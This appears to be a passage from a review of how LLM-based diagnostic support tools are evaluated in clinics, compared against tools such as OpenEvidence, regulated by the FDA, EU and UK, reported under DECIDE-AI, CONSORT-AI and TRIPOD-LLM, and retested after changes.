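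When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times higher if the clinician had used the tool. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, which might improve the record more than the care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, reduced this problem in a study at two clinics in Nigeria. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients as the health workers, then assessed the health workers' plans from before and after the model's feedback without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions.

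In Kenya, the experts rated about 92% of the 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of them fully and 57.3% partly. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4% of cases. Making the advice easier to act on might therefore achieve more than making it more accurate.

### OpenEvidence and other tools already in use

Clinicians already use commercial tools, including OpenEvidence, that retrieve medical literature. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search, on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. Each of 149 physicians saw pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written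 each answer.

The researchers calculated a win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, the Claude and Gemini models were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. On questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark, its lead in accuracy was smaller, at 14.1 points.

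The result is useful because the questions were real and the systems current, but it doesn't establish safety. Physicians stated which answer they preferred, and nobody measured missed diagnoses or harm to patients. The physicians spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, which is too short to check many sources. In the main analysis, they rated the quality of the sources without seeing the citations. The results were similar for a smaller group that did see them.

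OpenEvidence also ran the survey, although the study's authors don't work for the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of these respondents already had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians without an account.

Feng and colleagues discuss another study that reached the opposite conclusion, with general tools doing better than specialised ones, including OpenEvidence. That study used questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT and 12 physicians at one institution. Each kind of tool therefore did best on questions from its own users, so a hospital should compare them on its own clinicians' questions.

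Neither comparison isolates the effect of retrieval. To do that, an evaluator would have to run OpenEvidence's model without its literature search, which an outsider probably can't do. Kim, Sohn and colleagues recommend also checking whether such tools retrieve the necessary evidence and use it in their answers.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The current guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains how a 2016 law excludes some decision support from the definition of a device. The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026 to replace one from earlier that month. To qualify for the exclusion, software has to meet four conditions:

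1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision instead of replacing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The law firm Hooper Lundy says the FDA will now also tolerate software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Previously, the software had to offer a list of recommendations.

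The fourth condition matters most for retrieval. According to the National Law Review, the software should describe its data sources, methods, validation and limitations in plain language, and show information specific to the patient. A list of references is unlikely to be enough. In a multi-round system, the basis for a diagnosis also includes the patient's answers, the searches that followed and any passages that supported a different diagnosis. The system should therefore be designed to record and display all three.

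Software for urgent decisions may fail this condition because the clinician has no time to review anything. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are "time-critical". Software that advises patients directly doesn't fit the exclusion either, and the CITI Program, a research training provider, says it is generally a device. Much of the conversational software in this field would therefore need to meet device rules before American patients could use it. Software that qualifies for the exclusion can still be unsafe, since the conditions concern what it does and not how well it works.

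The European Union's rules are broader. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is usually at least a class IIa device, which requires an assessment by an independent body. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and adds requirements for risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, so these requirements and the dates they apply may have changed.

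In Great Britain, diagnostic software generally falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. Manufacturers must monitor their devices after release and report serious incidents, under stricter rules that took effect in June 2025. In England, two NHS safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require the manufacturer and the organisation using the software to identify hazards and document how they control them. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

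Rules in other countries can differ sharply. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

### What a study report should include

Three guidelines set out what researchers should report, each for a different kind of study.

DECIDE-AI covers early, small-scale use of AI decision support with real patients. Researchers who follow it should describe the users and their training, how the system fits into clinical work, how often users followed its advice, and any errors or safety problems. They should also report changes made to the system during the study, such as AMIE's change of model.

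Under CONSORT-AI, an extension of the standard checklist for randomized trials, researchers should report the exact version of the AI system, how staff selected and entered its input data, how its output affected decisions, and an analysis of its errors. Agweyu and colleagues followed this guideline. They reported the GPT-4o release and settings and published the full prompt.

TRIPOD-LLM applies to studies of language models in health care more generally. Researchers following it should report details such as the model's version, the prompts, the sources and dates of the data, how people or software judged the output, and the intended level of human oversight. Brodeur and colleagues used it for the AMIE study.

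So that others can reproduce a multi-round system's results, a study should report the language model, the edition of the knowledge base, the embedding model, the number of passages per search, and the rules for searching again and stopping. Following a reporting guideline makes a study easier to judge but doesn't correct a weak design.

### When to test again

A change to the system can call for more than a repeat of the matched comparison with and without retrieval. But repeating every clinical study after each new guideline would be impractical, so the retest should depend on what the change could affect. A reasonable minimum would be:

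| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Language model | All tests on past and simulated cases, with and without retrieval, followed by silent running or supervised use |
| Retriever or embedding model | Coverage of the needed facts, then diagnoses with and without retrieval, including a set of urgent cases |
| A few texts in the knowledge base | Cases of the affected diseases and those that resemble them, plus the urgent cases |
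| Prompt, number of rounds or stopping rule | Simulated conversations, with attention to premature commitment and deferral |
| New hospital, language or patient group | Local records, then silent running and supervised use |

An outside company that runs the model or search tool can also change it without the developer's knowledge. The developer should lock the version where possible and run a small set of test cases every day to detect unexpected changes.

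Monitoring after release can include far more patients than a trial. Penda's clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day, so monitoring there could cover 100,000 visits in a little over three months. But it requires finding out what happened to the patients, because a missed diagnosis is usually discovered only when the patient gets worse or sees another clinician. The Penda trial followed up by phone on days 3 and 14. A clinic could also check hospital admissions and review a random sample of consultations, including some in which the system seemed to work well.

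Changes in the alert rate can be ambiguous. During Penda's earlier study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. The clinicians may have been making fewer mistakes, as the researchers suggest, or learning to write notes that didn't trigger an alert. Reviewing a sample of the consultations themselves would help distinguish these explanations.

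A comparison group makes such changes easier to interpret. If missed diagnoses rise in winter, the cause could be the system or a change in which illnesses people have. A health service could introduce the system at its clinics in random order, so that clinics still waiting serve as a comparison. If earlier tests have found the model acceptably safe both with and without retrieval, and an ethics committee approves, the service could also switch retrieval off for a random share of consultations. That would measure what retrieval contributes to the care of real patients, which none of the clinic studies above tested.
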